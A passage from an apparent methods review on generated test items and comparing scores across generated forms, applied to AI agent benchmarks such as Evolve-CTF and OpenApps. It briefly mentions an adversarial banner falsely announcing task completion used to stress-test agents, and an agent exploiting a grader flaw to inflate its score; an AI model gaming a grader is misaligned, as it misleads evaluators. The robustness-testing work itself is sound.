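A correlation of .80 therefore means that *w* is half as large as *s*, and .88 means 37% as large. Part of *w* is sampling error, since only about 90 people answered each form. The rest is *within-template variance*, the real spread in difficulty among instances of one template. The high correlations show that hard templates stayed hard on every form, but instances of the same template could still differ noticeably in difficulty.

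### Less favorable results

Fu, Choe and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Automatic Item Generation*, tried three instances from each of 23 templates for a large-scale assessment and judged each template separately. Only nine templates produced equivalent instances. Five needed minor changes and nine needed major ones.

Fu and colleagues adapted a standard fairness check to "child items", the instances of one template. The original check looks for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when two groups of people with the same overall ability do unequally well on the same question. In the adapted version, if people of equal ability do better on one instance than on another from the same template, the instances aren't equally hard. This standard is stricter than a correlation across templates, so the GRE team's templates might have looked worse by this method.

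Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, found large differences in difficulty between instances of the same medical exam question. They generated four versions of a 50-question exam, which 2,218 final-year students at 12 British medical schools took. After the team removed four faulty questions, 21 of the remaining 46 had instances whose success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. Success on a question about kidney stones ranged from 30% to 60%, and students did better when the patient's pain ran from "loin to groin", the textbook description. In a question about a chronic lung disease, mentioning that the patient had lost 2 kilograms apparently led students to suspect cancer and order the wrong test.

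Some of these differences may come from the students rather than the questions. Westacott and colleagues assigned papers to whole schools, and the papers shared no questions that could be used to compare the groups' ability. The average success rate ranged from 55% to 65% across the papers, so differences in ability between schools could account for much of a 15-point gap. The researchers also chose the four most dissimilar of fifteen generated versions of each question, which makes large gaps more likely. But neither problem easily explains a 30-point gap. Expert panels estimating student performance on the kidney-stone question expected a range of only 8 points, so expert review would not have caught the gap.

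The largest of these studies took place in Luxembourg's national school tests. For *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) wrote 48 item models for picture-based mathematics questions and generated 612 instances. The data covered 35,058 pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5, about 22,400 of whom also answered one of six randomly assigned booklets of generated questions. One template asked children to put objects in order of size. Its designers expected descending order to be harder than ascending, and the kind of object pictured to make no difference.

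For each template, Sonnleitner and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that gave every instance its own difficulty. They then tried simpler models, which gave the same difficulty to all instances with the same radicals, or with the same radicals and picture context. They accepted a simpler model if it fit the answers about as well, and counted instances that still did not fit as outliers. By this standard, the designers' features and a few that the team found afterward explained the difficulty of about 80% of the instances on numbers and 54% of those on shapes. The paper's summary gives 82% and 65%, but these are averages across templates, with a template of six instances weighted the same as one of 48. In one template on shapes, no two of the 48 instances could be given the same difficulty.

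The picture context often affected difficulty when it should not have. It did so in six of the seven grade 1 number templates that varied it and seven of eight in grade 3, but only two of eight in grade 5. The researchers found no rule that would predict which pictures changed the difficulty. In eight of the 24 templates in each of the two subject areas, context also affected children from immigrant families differently from other children. Home language mattered much less, so the cause may be cultural familiarity more than reading. The same feature can therefore be an incidental for one group of test-takers and a radical for another.

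### Generated exams in university courses

Templates that change only numbers seem to produce versions that are closer in difficulty. In *Effect of Discrete and Continuous Parameter Variation on Difficulty in Automatic Item Generation*, Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019) studied questions written by college teachers and found that most parameters had no significant effect on difficulty. The exceptions tended to be parameters with fewer than ten possible values, which sometimes stood for different kinds of problem, such as a force pointing up instead of down. After seeing the results, the researchers could usually tell why a question's difficulty varied.

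Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Fair?*, examined how such differences affect a whole exam. Two computing courses at the University of Illinois gave each student a random selection from pools of similar questions, some handwritten and some generated. Fowler and colleagues fitted an item response model to the real answers, then simulated every student taking 100 versions of each exam 500 times. This let them separate the variation in a student's score due to differences between versions from the chance variation between attempts at the same version.

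In an introductory Python course, differences between versions caused about 68% of the variation in the first semester, but only 31% and 29% in the next two. The average effect on a student's score fell from 4.7 percentage points to 2.3 and 2.4. After the first semester, the instructor used its results to remove outlying questions from the pools, which probably explains the improvement. In a data structures course, where many pools contained the same question with different numbers, versions caused only about 9% of the variation.

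These figures depend on the fitted model, which worked less well for exams with few questions. On one such programming exam, the simulated effect of the version reached 19 points for some students. Fowler and colleagues attribute this to the model, which treats students who answered everything correctly as perfect.

Designers can also control difficulty well in subjects that they understand in detail. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a critical review, covers generators for tasks such as number series and mental rotation. The generators' designers estimated how much each radical adds to difficulty and summed the effects. The predicted difficulties correlated with the measured ones at .89 to .96. Like the correlations in the GRE study, these cover questions that range from easy to hard, so they don't guarantee that two particular instances are equally hard.

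### When unequal instances cause no bias

In the GRE simulation, using instances of unequal difficulty made scores less precise but did not make them too high or too low on average. This result holds for real tests only under certain conditions.

When instances are assigned at random, an easy one is as likely to go to a strong test-taker as to a weak one, so the advantage averages out over many instances. It does not average out if a whole school receives the easier paper, or if a tester changes the generator between testing one agent and testing another.

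The instances' average difficulty must also match the value used in scoring. In the simulation it always did, because the program drew the instances' difficulties from a distribution centered on the original question. With a real template, most new instances may be harder than the original question, for example because the original had round numbers or an unusually familiar setting. If the instances on a test are on average 0.3 units harder than the scoring assumes, the test will underestimate everyone's ability by 0.3 units. Making the test longer reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias.

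Scoring with a curve that is too steep can bias ability estimates even when the average difficulty is right. For example, a person with ability 1 solves an average of 73% of the questions from the calendar template, whose instances have difficulties of −1 and 1. A tester who assumes that every instance has a difficulty of 0 would expect 82%, and would therefore estimate the person's ability at 0.65. Similarly, a person with ability −1 would get an estimate of −0.65. Bejar and colleagues avoided this bias in the simulation by scoring with the flattened curve. When they rescored the real adaptive test with the original curves, neither the average nor the correlation with GRE scores changed. Most questions in an adaptive test are close to the person's level, where the steep and flat curves nearly meet, so the choice of curve may matter less than on a fixed form.

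Chen, Hartline and Zoeter point out in *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* that a simple average of a student's marks is fair on average across random draws of questions, but can be unfair to a student who draws harder questions than others. They therefore try to estimate how each student would have scored on the entire question bank.

Modeling the differences between instances can recover some of the lost precision. In simulations from *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items* (Yan, 2023), ability estimates became more accurate when the model included the effects of incidentals on difficulty, especially when instances of a template varied widely.

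### Finding the bad templates

Graf, Peterson and colleagues (2005), in *Psychometric and Cognitive Analysis as a Bias for the Design and Revision*, describe developing item models as a cycle of evaluation and revision. The studies above suggest how a tester could do this.

1. Draw the trial instances at random, and add a few with extreme slot values. If one value in ten makes a question much harder, three random instances will miss it 73% of the time, and twenty will miss it 12% of the time.

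2. Assign the instances to test-takers at random, and give everyone some common questions. The common questions show whether the groups differ in ability, which Westacott and colleagues could not check. An agent can also attempt the same instance many times with its memory cleared, so repeated runs can replace a crowd of test-takers. The results then describe the difficulty for that agent only.

3. Compare the spread in success rates with the spread that chance would produce. For *k* instances with *n* independent attempts each, success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and an average of *p̄*, calculate

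   X² = *n* Σ(*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)² / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)).

Suppose three instances have success rates of 62%, 58% and 45% after 200 attempts each. The chi-squared statistic, X², is about 12.8. It would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time if the instances were equally hard, so the tester flags the template. At that threshold, a check of 23 templates whose instances are all equally hard would still flag about one by chance, so a large collection may need a stricter threshold.

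4. Estimate how large the difference is. With enough attempts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and with few attempts a serious one can go unnoticed. In the example, the observed variance of the three success rates is 0.0079 and chance accounts for 0.0012. The remaining 0.0067 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. *A Framework for the Pre-Calibration of Automatically Generated Items* offers a fuller model, which includes separate mean and variance parameters for judging the quality of a generator. The tester should decide in advance how much spread is acceptable, since a practice test can tolerate more than an admissions exam.

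5. Put the easiest and hardest instances of each flagged template side by side and look for the cause, starting with slots that have only a few possible values. An instance with two correct answers needs a repair to the answer key. If a supposed incidental has changed the difficulty, the tester can narrow its range, hold it constant, or treat it as a radical and give every form the same mix of its values.

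6. Test the revised template on new instances. An explanation found by searching through one set of results may fit them by coincidence, and Sonnleitner and colleagues call for a confirmatory study of their own templates for this purpose. If the new instances still differ too much, drop the template or calibrate each instance separately, which gives up the saving that templates were meant to provide.

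## How AI agents respond to changes that should not matter

In Luxembourg's school tests, changing the objects pictured in a question sometimes changed its difficulty, although the designers had expected it not to. Designers of agent tests similarly assume that names, colors and wording don't affect difficulty. If an agent's score falls when one of these changes, its ability may be fragile, meaning that it relied on some feature of the original version that has nothing to do with the skill. But the change may instead have made the task harder for anyone. In that case the fault is in the test, because the designer mistook a radical (a feature that affects difficulty) for an incidental (one that doesn't).

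### Security challenges with rewritten code

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) studied security challenges in which an agent has to recover a secret string from a program with a deliberate weakness. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a program's code without changing what the program does. It can rename variables and functions, and it can insert comments, conditionals, functions or loops that have no effect. It can also run the result through an obfuscator, which makes code deliberately hard to read. Combining these options gave 24 versions, including the original, of each of 16 challenges. The researchers used a reference solution to confirm that each version could still be solved.

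Thirteen configurations of nine models attempted every version five times, so each version's success rate averages 1,040 attempts.

| Change to the code | Original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Conditionals inserted | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Functions inserted | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| All four inserted | 64.0% | 55.7% |
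| Obfuscated, with or without insertions | 22.9–28.8% | 23.6–27.4% |

Renaming alone lowered success by less than one percentage point, so the models did not depend on helpful names. Most single insertions also had little effect, though loops lowered success by almost ten points. Combining all four kinds of insertion lowered success much more, to 64.0%. The tool kept these versions about as long as those with one kind, so length alone can't explain the drop.

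Three of the 16 challenges inflate the scores for obfuscated code. They were so easy that nearly every model solved every version, and they contribute almost 19 percentage points to each average. If every attempt at them succeeded, the success rate on the other 13 was about 5% to 12%.

In 97.9% of the failures, the model used up its limit of 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Only 1.1% ended with three wrong answers. The models also made almost twice as many tool calls on the versions with all four insertions as on the originals. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes mostly made the models do more work and did not typically cause faulty reasoning. Some of these attempts might have succeeded with a larger limit, but the team did not try one because of the cost. The 64.0% success rate therefore applies only to the 200,000-token limit.

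The team started with 38 challenges, kept the 21 that several earlier models could reliably solve, and then dropped five for technical reasons. Choosing solvable challenges was sensible, because the effect of rewriting a challenge can't be measured if no model can solve it. However, scores that start at 98% can hardly rise, and they differ too little between models to give a clear original ranking to compare with the ranking after a change.

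Selecting only tasks that an agent has already solved can by itself produce a drop in scores on fresh versions. Suppose a generator makes easy and hard versions of each task equally often, and a tester keeps only the tasks whose published version the agent solved. Those published versions will be easier than average, so the agent will tend to do worse on fresh versions even if it hasn't memorized the published ones. Evolve-CTF is less prone to this problem because added code was unlikely to make a challenge easier, and the 98.0% comes from new attempts after the selection.

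### Everyday apps in different colors and languages

Many agents work through a screen instead of reading code. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list, and wrote fifteen short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the list. Each app had a default version and seven variants. Three variants changed the appearance, using dark colors, black and white, or a hard-to-read font. The other four changed the content by translating it into German or adding long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, such as a banner claiming that the task was already complete.

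The team ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total. The most striking result concerns a small model, Kimi-VL, whose average success ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. Those averages leave out the tasks that Kimi-VL never solved in any version. Over all the tasks, its success ranged from 29% to 2%. The strongest agents varied much less:

| Agent | Default | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
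| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (difficult font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark colors) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS | 41% | 5% (dark colors) | 43% (difficult font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading) |

GPT-4o did worst on the default version, so none of the changes lowered its average. Its average varied by 6 points across the eight versions, and Claude's varied by 13. Chance could explain all of GPT-4o's variation. Ullrich and colleagues report using three random seeds per task for their main comparison. Judging by how much results on the default version varied between runs, three attempts per task would spread eight equally hard versions over roughly 10 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Claude. But some of the published percentages imply more than three attempts. With ten, chance would account for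 only about 6 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude, so part of Claude's variation may be real.

Results for single tasks are even less certain. GPT-4o's success at forwarding a message ranged from 0% to 43% across the eight versions, but 43% could be just three successes in seven attempts. If the true rate were 12% in every version and each had seven attempts, at least one version would reach three successes more than a quarter of the time. GPT-4o also varied most on this task, so chance is most likely to have exaggerated the difference here.

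UI-TARS, which sees only an image of the screen, did so much worse with dark colors that chance can't explain it. In a further experiment at the highest resolution, it succeeded 69% of the time with the default colors and 6% with dark ones. At the middle resolution, the figures were 63% and 61%. Because lowering the resolution almost removed the difference, the dark colors can't have made the tasks themselves much harder, and the agent's trouble was with the combination of dark colors and the highest resolution.

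The information an agent receives about an app often affects its success more than the app's appearance does. In a test on simple navigation, to-do and calendar tasks, GPT-4o succeeded every time when given both an image and a text description of the page, but only 11% of the time with the image alone. Dark colors changed neither figure.

Some of the eight versions change more than incidental details. A banner that falsely announces success could mislead a person, and someone who knows no German would struggle with the German version. Without results from people, it is unclear how much of the range across versions comes from sensitivity to harmless changes and how much comes from obstacles that the designers added on purpose. The agents are also much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may react differently to the same changes.

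### Searching a template for its hardest instances

Some numbers make an instance harder even when the reasoning stays the same, and a random sample may contain few of the hardest instances.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for them. For each template, they collect up to 200 responses in which the model solved an instance correctly. They represent a response by the average of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and measure how far a new response lies from the correct ones:

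*D* = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ).

Here *h* is the average activation for the new response, while μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the averages for the correct responses. A larger *D* means the new response's activations are less like those of the correct responses. The search changes one slot at a time, keeps the sixteen instances with the largest *D*, and repeats this for fifteen rounds.

The team applied the search to GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 templates for school mathematics problems, and compared the results with those from a random sample of the same size. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on the instances the search tried than on the original problems, and 9.7% lower on the random instances. For the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. All the models in the study date from 2024.

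This shows that an average over random instances can hide a group of instances on which a model often fails, which matters when a single failure would be serious. The search deliberately picks instances that are bad for one model, so it doesn't show that the random average was wrong. The results also don't compare models on the same questions, because each model gets its own selection.

A tester also cannot tell from *D* why a model failed. The calculation uses the model's own response, and a wrong response will tend to look different from a correct one, so it is unsurprising that accuracy falls as *D* rises. Measures based only on the question's text predicted failure little better than chance. Mondorf and colleagues interpret the failures as brittleness, but a tester would learn more by giving the instances found for one model to other models and to people. If those models and people also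 failed, the instances themselves would probably be hard.

### Experts' difficulty labels

Designers could avoid this circularity by having experts judge difficulty in advance. The difficulty levels in PARAMETR-Bench did not match models' scores, but that comparison used only two seeds per level. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger test, with 150 engineering problem templates and fifteen instances of each. Three experts rated every template from 1 to 3 on each of three criteria: the concepts, the mathematics and the number of steps it requires. Each template's difficulty score was the sum of its median ratings on the three criteria. Templates scoring 3 or 4 were classed as easy, 5 or 6 as intermediate, and 7 to 9 as advanced.

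All eleven models scored lower on advanced templates than on easy ones, by 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found only one statistically significant gap with its preferred test and four with another. One reason so few gaps were significant is that the top five models scored 94% to 98% even on advanced templates, so their gaps could only be small.

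Solution length predicted errors better than the labels did. Across the models, each additional intermediate quantity in the reference solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by 21%, so five more would multiply the odds by about 2.6. The labels apply to whole templates, but in 92 of the 150 templates, different instances require different solution paths. In one template, the task is to calculate the peak flow of stormwater from a piece of land. Some instances have a single land use, while others have two and require a weighted average first. The seed therefore changes a radical, a feature that affects difficulty, while the label stays the same.

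Gull and colleagues also tested wording, which designers commonly treat as incidental. They reworded 275 questions while keeping every number, unit and symbol, and found no significant change in any model's score. For nine of the eleven models, the data were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than five points in either direction. Wording therefore seems to be incidental for most of these models on these problems.

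A model may solve some instances of a template and fail others even if they are all equally hard. GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.9% overall and solved all fifteen instances of 72% of the templates. If it had failed each instance independently with a probability of 3.1%, it would have solved all fifteen instances of only about 62% of the templates. Occasional random failures can therefore produce many partly solved templates, so a single success followed by a failure is poor evidence of fragility.

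### Telling a fragile ability from a harder task

Testing people on both versions is the most direct way to check whether the change made the task harder. If people with the same tools and time limits also do worse on the changed version, it is probably harder. If they do equally well on both, the difficulty is specific to the agent, though the agent may be misreading the screen rather than misunderstanding the task. None of these four studies made this comparison. Gull and colleagues came closest by having experts solve one instance of each template by hand, and 459 of the 504 comparable answers matched the key to within 1%. This helps validate the answer keys, but solving one instance per template doesn't show whether a template's instances are equally hard.

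A tester can also give the agent more time or better tools. If it then does as well on the changed version as on the original, it still has the ability but needs more effort to use it. This would be the obvious follow-up to Evolve-CTF, where nearly all failures came from the token limit. Honarvar and colleagues found little difference between normal and high reasoning settings, but both had the same limit, so the high setting did not give the models more tokens to work with. If a gap remains however large the budget, the need for extra effort doesn't explain it, and the tester still has to find out whether people also find the changed version harder.

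Comparing how far several agents' scores drop provides further evidence. Suppose success follows the item response curve with no guessing and a discrimination of 1 for every question. Making a task harder then raises its difficulty, *b*, by the same amount for every agent, but it doesn't lower every score by the same number of points. If *b* rises by 2, an agent that succeeded 98% of the time falls to 87%, while one that succeeded 60% of the time falls to 17%. A larger drop for the weaker agent therefore doesn't prove that its ability is more fragile. But in this model the added difficulty can't put the weaker agent ahead, so a clear reversal in the order means that the change affected the agents differently.

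In OpenApps, misleading descriptions reversed the ranking of two models. Kimi-VL fell from 21% on the default version to 7%, while Qwen2.5-VL rose from 8% to 23%. A general increase in difficulty could not have produced both changes. Much of Qwen2.5-VL's gain came from one task, opening a named page, where its success rate rose from 6% to 100%.

The same model suggests another interpretation of the combined insertions in Evolve-CTF, whose effect Honarvar and colleagues describe as "greater than the sum of its parts". In percentage points this is true, since the four single insertions lowered success by 17 points in total and the combination lowered it by 34. But when success is near 100%, a given increase in difficulty lowers it by fewer points than it would in the middle of the range. Adding the four effects on the scale of *b* predicts a success rate of about 40%, lower than the observed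 64.0%. This calculation is rough, because it treats averages over many models and challenges as if they belonged to one, and the combined version contained fewer insertions of each kind. Still, several changes that each look harmless when success starts at 98% could together make a task much harder, even if combining them adds no difficulty of its own.

The ranking of the agents isn't enough to determine why their scores changed. Agents trained on similar data may share a weakness, so a drop in all their scores could still come from fragile ability. A reversal in the ranking can also reflect a real difference in skill, for instance if one agent reads German better than another. That difference should affect the score only if the test is meant to measure it.

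## When scores from two generated forms can be compared

Suppose one agent solves 28 of 40 generated calendars, and another agent solves 25 of 40 different ones. The first agent may be better at scheduling, or it may have received an easier form (set of calendars) or been lucky. Educational testers have the same problem whenever candidates take different versions of an exam. However, much of their theory assumes that the versions match more closely than random draws from a generator usually do.

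### True score and error

In *classical test theory*, a test-taker's observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E.

In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) define the true score as the average score that the test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test, so the errors average out to zero. A true score includes anything that affects every repetition in the same way, so it is not a perfect measure of ability. For example, an agent that exploits a flaw in the calendar test's grader has a higher true score without being better at scheduling.

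The tester has to decide what counts as a repetition, and Lee and Harris stress that no choice is right in every case. If each repetition uses new calendars but the same instruction, variation in scores caused by the calendars counts as error, while the effect of the instruction's wording counts as part of the true score.

When errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of observed scores is the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors. *Reliability* is the share of observed-score variance that comes from true scores. Testers can estimate it by giving the same people two equivalent forms and correlating the scores. This estimate is called *alternate-form reliability*. If *r* is the reliability and *S* is the standard deviation of the observed scores, the typical error in a single score is *S*√(1 − *r*), the *standard error of measurement*.

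### How closely two forms can match

The theory distinguishes several relations between two forms, A and B:

| Relation | Condition | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Every agent has the same true score on both forms, and the error variances are equal | Each of the 40 instances on A has an equally hard partner on B |
| Tau-equivalent | Every agent has the same true score on both forms, but the error variances may differ | B has the same mix of calendars as A but twice as many, and both scores are percentages |
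| Essentially tau-equivalent | The true scores differ by the same amount for every agent | B is five points harder for everyone |
| Congeneric | The true scores lie on a straight line, T_B = α + βT_A | B also spreads the agents' true scores 20% further apart |
| Randomly parallel | Both forms are random samples from the same source | The generator made A and B from two random seeds |

*Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (Lord and Novick, 1968) introduced tau-equivalence. *Statistical Analysis of Sets of Congeneric Tests* (Jöreskog, 1971) used the looser congeneric model, which includes parallel and tau-equivalent tests as special cases.

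Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) did not require equivalence. They asked how well a tester can generalize from one observation to a universe of possible observations, and required only that the observation be a random sample from that universe. This approach became *generalizability theory*. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) point out in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* that random sampling is a much weaker assumption than equal variances and equal correlations.

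Two forms can be randomly parallel without being equally hard, because the term refers to how the tester obtained them. The agent from the first section solves 90% of short calendars and 50% of long ones. If the generator makes both kinds equally often, the number of short calendars on a form of 40 varies with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and each short calendar that replaces a long one raises the agent's expected score by one percentage point. Its expected scores differ by at least five points for nearly a third of all pairs of forms.

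Two random forms may not even be congeneric. Added difficulty usually lowers scores most for agents in the middle of the scale, so plotting true scores on one form against those on the other gives a curve instead of a straight line. If agents also have different strengths, no single curve will fit them all.

A tester can make the forms more alike by putting exactly 20 short and 20 long calendars on each, but some differences will remain. Lord (1964), in *Nominally and Rigorously Parallel Test Forms*, observes that forms used interchangeably are never rigorously parallel in practice, despite all efforts, and derives a different standard error of measurement for them.

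### Ranking agents and reporting an absolute score

Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, split a score into four parts: the overall average, an effect of the person, an effect of the form, and a remainder. The remainder contains other errors and any tendency of a form to suit one person better than another.

If every agent takes the same form, the form's effect raises or lowers all their scores equally, so it can't change their ranking. But a statement such as "this agent solves 70% of the generator's calendars" must still allow for the chance that the form was easier or harder than average. If each agent takes a different form, the form's effect can also change the ranking.

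A tester who only wants to rank agents should therefore give them all the same fresh form. Brennan (2004) notes in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models* that fixing a condition in this way narrows the interpretation the result supports. The ranking holds for those 40 calendars, and another form might produce a different ranking. For example, a form with many double-booked rooms favors an agent that handles rooms well.

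Giving everyone a different form has advantages too, since candidates can't pass their questions on to the next person. *Generalizability Theory for Randomly Parallel Testing* (Lee, Kim and Shin, 2026) develops methods for tests in which people receive different but similar sets of questions from templates or AI systems. It focuses on scores that measure how much of a defined domain a person has mastered, and estimates a standard error for individual scores instead of one for the whole test. The methods cover designs in which people share questions and designs in which each person has their own.

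### Six agents on two calendar forms

The following invented scores show how a tester might compare two forms. Six agents attempt each calendar once, 40 on form A and 40 on form B.

| Agent | Form A | Form B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36 | 35 | 1 |
| Q | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| R | 28 | 30 | −2 |
| S | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| T | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| U | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Mean | 26.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Variance | 55.6 | 60.8 | 10.4 |

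Parallel forms should have equal means and variances, apart from chance, and a high correlation if they are reliable. Here the variances are close and the correlation is .91. Form B looks harder by two calendars, or five percentage points, but with only six agents, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to 5.4 calendars. Form B could be slightly easier than form A or more than 13 percentage points harder, so we can't tell from these data whether the forms are equally difficult.

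The correlation is just as uncertain, with a 95% interval from about .38 to .99. It also depends on which agents take part. P is much better than U on any form, and such large gaps raise the correlation. Among Q, R and S, which are closer in ability, it is only .34. Lee and Harris warn that reliability coefficients are much more sensitive to the group of test-takers than the standard error of measurement is. The standard error here is about 2.3 calendars, or 5.7 percentage points, and it is more useful than the correlation for judging whether Q and R really differ.

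Now suppose the tester had given R only form A and Q only form B. R would have scored 28 out of 40, or 70%, and Q 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. Together they solved 53 of 80 calendars, or 66.25%. If both had this same true success rate, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

√(0.6625 × 0.3375 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.106,

or 10.6 percentage points. The observed difference of 7.5 points is only 0.7 standard errors. Two equally good agents would differ by at least three calendars in about 55% of such comparisons. The 95% interval for R's real advantage runs from −13 to 28 points. This calculation already allows for easy and hard draws, provided that the generator draws every calendar independently.

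If Q and R had swapped forms, Q would have outscored R by 31 to 30. Over both forms, R leads by 58 to 56, which is no evidence of a difference.

A shared form would have made the comparison fairer, but a lead of three calendars could still be luck. In the best case for R, it solves every calendar that Q solves and three more. If the agents were equally good, each of those three calendars would be as likely to favor Q as R, and all three would favor the same agent a quarter of the time.

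### Converting scores from one form to another

When forms differ in difficulty, exam boards usually adjust the scores. Brennan defines *equating* as transforming the scores on one form to the scale of another, where both follow the same specifications for content and statistics. The simplest useful method is a linear conversion that gives both sets of scores the same mean and standard deviation. For a score *x* on form B, the equivalent on form A is

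mean_A + (SD_A / SD_B)(*x* − mean_B) = 26 + 0.96(*x* − 24).

Q's 25 on form B becomes 27, which reduces R's lead from three calendars to one. But the difference between the forms was estimated from only six agents, so Q's equivalent score could be anywhere from about 24 to 30. An adjustment this imprecise can add more error than it removes.

The data for equating can come from several designs:

- In a *single-group design*, the same people take both forms, usually with half of them starting on each form.
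- In a *random-groups design*, chance decides who takes which form, so that the groups have similar ability on average.
- In an *anchor design*, the groups may differ in ability, but both also answer a common set of questions, which shows how much of the gap between their scores comes from the groups.

These designs let researchers separate the difficulty of the forms from the ability of the people taking them, which Westacott and colleagues could not do with their medical exam papers.

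### Lord's argument that equating is impossible or unnecessary

In 1980, Frederic Lord proposed a standard called *equity*. Among people with the same true score, the converted scores from one form should have exactly the same distribution as the scores on the other. Otherwise, some people would have a reason to prefer one form. Brennan (2010) explains in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* that this standard makes equating "either impossible or unnecessary" when scores contain error, because the forms can meet it only if they are indistinguishable, and then there is nothing to convert.

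Two forms can be tau-equivalent, meaning that every agent has the same true score on both, and still give an agent different chances of passing. Suppose a generator produces one form with 20 calendars and another with 40, and the pass mark is 80%. An agent with a true score of 70% passes the short form 24% of the time but the long one only 11% of the time, because luck affects scores more on a short test. An agent with a true score of 90% does better on the long form, passing it 98% of the time instead of 96%. Making the short form harder to pass would bring the weaker agent's two pass rates closer together but widen the gap for the stronger one.

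In practice, testers accept weaker standards than Lord's. *First-order equity* requires only that people with the same true score get the same average on both forms after conversion, and *second-order equity* requires that their scores also vary by the same amount on both. Brennan shows that a linear conversion satisfies both if the forms are equally reliable and the error variance is the same at every level of true score. Success rates don't have constant error variance. With 40 calendars, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points for an agent that solves half of them and 4.7 for one that solves 90%. Forms of different difficulty will therefore usually satisfy second-order equity only approximately. If the conversion has to follow a curve, even first-order equity is generally approximate, although high reliability tends to make the approximation better.

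Theorists still disagree about how much Lord proved. Van der Linden, in *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, finds an incorrect statistical assumption in the proof but concludes that the theorem still holds because test scores come in whole steps. If the problem is relaxed, however, any two forms that measure the same ability can be equated. Dorans (2013), in *On Attempting to Do What Lord Said Was Impossible*, had earlier criticized van der Linden for keeping only two of the requirements for equating. Dorans argues that the discarded requirements are useful in practice and that testers can check whether a conversion meets them.

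The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity a tenet instead of a requirement. Testers aim for equity, knowing they won't fully achieve it, because schools need to draw the same conclusion from the same score even if two pupils answered almost entirely different questions. Under the professional *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), testers should be open about where scores are imprecise. The *Standards* require standard errors at several score levels unless there is evidence that the error is constant, according to Gui's *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026). They also call for an investigation when precision is likely to differ substantially between subgroups.

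### What changes when the test-takers are agents

Testers rarely give every human test-taker two full forms. According to Lee and Harris, doing so doubles the testing time and assumes that people don't remember the first form, improve with practice, get tired or change in ability between the two. This is much easier with agents, because a tester can clear the agent's memory, restore the environment and run the next form, provided that the developer doesn't update the model in between. To guard against such an update, the tester can alternate instances from the two forms instead of running one form after the other.

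Generating many forms also lets a tester approximate an agent's true score, which is its average over endless repetitions of the test. If an agent with a true success rate of 70% takes twenty forms of 40 calendars each, the standard error of its average is about 1.6 percentage points. Where this is practical, every agent can take every form, and the tester doesn't need to equate the forms.

A shortage of independent agents makes it hard to compare the difficulty of two forms. A school test may have thousands of candidates, but a tester may have only a dozen models, several of them versions of one another. Related models are likely to have trouble with the same instances, so six versions from one company provide less information about the difficulty of the two forms than six unrelated models would.

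Two forms can also be parallel for one family of agents and not for another. Suppose form A has 25 short and 15 long calendars, and form B has 15 short and 25 long ones. Agents that can run code solve 80% of both kinds, so they have a true score of 80% and the same error variance on each form. Agents that can't run code solve 90% of the short calendars and 50% of the long ones, so their true scores are 75% on form A and 65% on form B. A tester who tried the forms only on agents that can run code would call them parallel, and would underrate every agent that can't run code and received form B.

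Under Lord and Novick's strict definition, test forms are parallel only if they match in every subpopulation that will take the test. Agents differ enough for this requirement to matter. In OpenApps, for example, a form with light screens and a form with dark ones would be far from parallel for UI-TARS, even if GPT-4o scored the same on both.

The same problem affects tests of people who work with an AI assistant. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, measure how often a candidate could succeed on each question by just copying the assistant's output. They argue that testers must repeat this measurement whenever the AI model or the question's surface changes. Two forms may be equally easy to pass by copying from one assistant but not by copying from its successor.

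Equating can still help when a new agent takes a new form and some older agents are no longer available. An anchor of repeated questions is risky, because those questions could enter the training data of later models. The tester can instead keep a few open-weight models as anchor agents and run them unchanged on every new form. Their scores show how the difficulty has shifted for agents like them, so the anchor agents should come from different model families and have roughly the same range of ability as the agents under test.

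## Choosing how many templates and how many instances to run

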